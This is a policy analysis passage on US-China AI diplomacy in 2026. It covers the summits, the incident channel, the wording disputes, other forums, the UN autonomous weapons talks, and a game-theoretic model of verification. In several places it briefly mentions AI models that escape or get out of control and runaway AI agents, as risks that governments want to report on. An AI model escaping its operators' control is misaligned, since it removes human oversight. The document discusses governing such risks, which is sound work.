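After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks. The Chinese announcement contained nothing about the agenda. As in 2024, the two sides seemed to want to discuss different things. Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors, while China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had talked before the summit about a "race to the top" on safety and checking the brakes before setting off.

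China and the United States also agreed on the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. It adds that the new trade board covers only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes AI and advanced chips. Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that neither country signed anything on AI, and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale weren't reaching buyers. Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

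Two leaders can agree on a vague phrase at a summit, but if it doesn't commit anyone to a meeting or a task, officials have to negotiate the substance afterwards.

### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced more, although the two presidents seemed far apart beforehand. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too.

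Polls show that people worry more about AI in the United States than in China, yet the American president resisted rules on AI and the Chinese president asked for them. Their statements don't prove what either president believes, since a government that thinks its country is behind gains more from rules that slow the leading country.

Yet the concrete proposal came from the United States. Bessent suggested an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and by the end of the week both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel in separate texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the table compares their wording.

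| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

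The difference in wording does no harm as long as both terms cover all AI. But an official who wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could read "super intelligence" in its older, narrower sense and argue that the system involved was far less advanced than that. Two states can have different reasons for a rule, but they need to agree on what it covers, and a one-sentence definition would be enough to do that here.

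The word "incident" is a bigger problem because the American fact sheet doesn't define it, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, focuses more on models that escape or get out of control. It argues that the two countries first have to agree on what counts as a "major risk", and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report one.

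The two governments also disagreed about what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Beijing, a foreign journalist said the narrow new channel looked more like the American approach than China's broader one, and asked whether China was changing its position. The foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations (UN) should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

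China accepted an American design without giving up its own, so the two countries reached an agreement without sharing reasons for it. This let officials set up a channel within a week, but it also means that the next question, such as whether other countries can join, will reopen the dispute.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may matter as much as the AI channel if an AI system malfunctions near a warship.

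### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

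The Chinese account of the meeting contains no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention the armed forces. In 2024, by contrast, both governments confirmed the nuclear understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by late November neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

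Even Bessent's version is loose. He didn't define a "major" operation, and a human can be "involved" by pressing a button to approve 200 targets that a computer selected. An adviser should therefore treat his version as an American report of what two leaders said, not yet as a safety norm between their countries.

It's unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the AI dialogue that both texts had promised. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as planned for that month. An essay published alongside, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), proposes that the countries next discuss the duties developers have before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have published any result by early December. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

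After two and a half years of diplomacy, the two countries have an understanding on nuclear weapons, an incident channel without a definition of an incident, and an unwritten statement on military AI. These show that states can take first steps despite perceiving the risks differently. But neither government has yet given up anything it clearly wanted, so it's unclear whether rules they accept for different reasons would survive if keeping them required giving something up.

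### Routes for Europe and Japan

European countries and Japan can't currently join the channel between China and the United States, but they can work in several wider forums. Each of these forums either leaves out one of the two powers or has to keep its demands modest to keep both involved.

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, Japan and the EU all signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This remains the strongest language about catastrophe that the four have agreed on. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu from China, promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China, Japan and the EU signed a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain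 refused.

Japan launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 while it chaired the G7, a group of large democracies. The process produced 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report how they follow the code through a system run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The code is voluntary, like Japan's AI law, so it places little burden on members. China isn't in the G7 and didn't help write the code, so it is unlikely to adopt the code under its current name. Drafters of another agreement could still copy the code's list of risks and its reporting questions.

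The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger, has a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it in September 2024, and Japan followed in early 2025. But the treaty lets states exempt their national security activities, the ones most relevant to a race between great powers.

China and the United States have each supported a non-binding UN resolution that the other proposed. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among its sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI abilities, with American support. Washington could treat its own resolution as a text about safety, while Beijing could treat its own as one about development.

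In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel would be well suited to building a shared assessment of the risks, because governments would find it hard to dismiss as a rival's work. The main obstacle is the American position. Kratsios rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme of control", and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

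European countries and Japan have more influence over chips than over summit texts. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. A "chips for safety" deal that included equipment would need their consent, and they could ask for a say in its safety terms. They could also contribute to the payment. If the second state in the model needs a payment of 2 and the American Congress will accept only 1.5, other states that fear a catastrophe could provide the remaining 0.5.

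### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a forum with many countries can move. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) in The Science Diplomat. Governments did not decide whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

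The conference works by consensus, so any state could have blocked the decision. Leaving the legal form open kept every state in the talks. The states have agreed to write a rule before deciding how far it will bind them, which may only postpone failure. But a detailed draft could also help, because governments would know what they'd be giving up.

Much of the outcome will depend on how an agreement defines the weapons it covers. In a 2018 position paper, China described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban limited to weapons with all of these features would be easy to sign, because hardly any army wants a weapon it can't stop, but it would leave most military AI untouched.

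The decision came two days after the Shenzhen meeting and deals with a similar subject. If Trump and Xi did agree on human involvement, their negotiators in Geneva could write it into the draft, which would be a good test of whether the agreement has any content.

### Rivalry and verification

Many analysts think the real obstacle to an agreement is competition between China and the United States. In their view, the two would compete even if they saw the risks in exactly the same way, because neither can accept falling behind and neither can check what the other is doing. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The Heritage Foundation's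 *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the May summit, likewise found strategic competition unchanged.

Recent events show that fear of catastrophe doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was worried enough to announce a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, but in the same statement he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Trump has argued for racing on the grounds that "whoever wins with AI wins."

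We can extend the model to see why shared fear isn't enough to make both states hold back. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both go ahead. Each would then get 6 − 10 = −4, so both prefer joint restraint, which is worth 0. But a state that secretly goes ahead alone gains more, say 14, because it gets the whole lead. Assume the chance of catastrophe is half as large with only one project running. The cheater then gets 14 − 5 = 9, which is more than it would get from joint restraint. If each state expects the other to reason this way and fears being left behind, both go ahead and get −4.

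Inspections can change this. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch the cheater early, after which the other state goes ahead too and both get −4. Cheating is then worth

9 × (1 − *d*) − 4 × *d* = 9 − 13*d*,

which is below zero if *d* is more than about 69%. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if both go ahead | Value if both go ahead | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
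|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +2 | +12 | no chance is high enough |
| 8% | −2 | +10 | 83% |
| 10% | −4 | +9 | 69% |
| 15% | −9 | +6.5 | 42% |
| 20% | −14 | +4 | 22% |

Verification is necessary, but how good it has to be depends on how dangerous the parties think AI is. States that put the risk at 20% could trust each other even with fairly poor inspections, while states that put it at 8% would need very good ones.

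The table also shows a weakness of payments. A state that puts the risk at 4% will sign if it receives 3, but it then has an incentive to take the money and cheat. If the payments stop when inspectors catch it, the chance of detection has to exceed about 92% for it to comply. Getting such a state to sign is therefore much easier than getting it to comply, and states that joined for the money need the closest inspection.

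Inspectors would find it harder to detect a trained model than a missile, because satellites can often find silos and launchers, while a model is a file that fits on a few disks. Training the most powerful models is hard to hide, though, because it takes huge numbers of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips could regularly store a fingerprint of the model they're working on. A company would hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would check the fingerprints on a sample of chips against it. Both governments would have to know where the chips are and let inspectors near them. Nobody has yet shown that this would work between rivals, and inspectors would learn little about what companies do with a finished model.

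States can break an agreement that has no verification, even when they share an interest in avoiding the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, although plague is as dangerous to Russians as to anyone else.

The objection is weaker against the kind of agreement that China and the United States have made, which doesn't require inspections. A warning about a runaway AI agent usually helps the country that sends it, because the other side can protect its networks and is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. But a warning also reveals what a state's models can do and how badly its companies have secured them, so officials may wait too long to send one. A fixed deadline for reporting would help, because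 sending a warning would then seem more routine and less like an admission of fault.

Rivalry also depends partly on how leaders perceive the risks. Winning the race is valuable only if the winner can control what it has built. A president who thought that a more advanced system would probably escape its operators would put the gain from a secret lead far below 14. Better information may not end the competition, though, because leaders can also convince themselves that their own engineers will be more careful than the other side's.

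The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help with both problems. If Chinese and American specialists ran the same test on their own models and compared the results, their estimates of the danger might move closer together. They would also gain practice in checking each other's claims before either government had to rely on them for its security.
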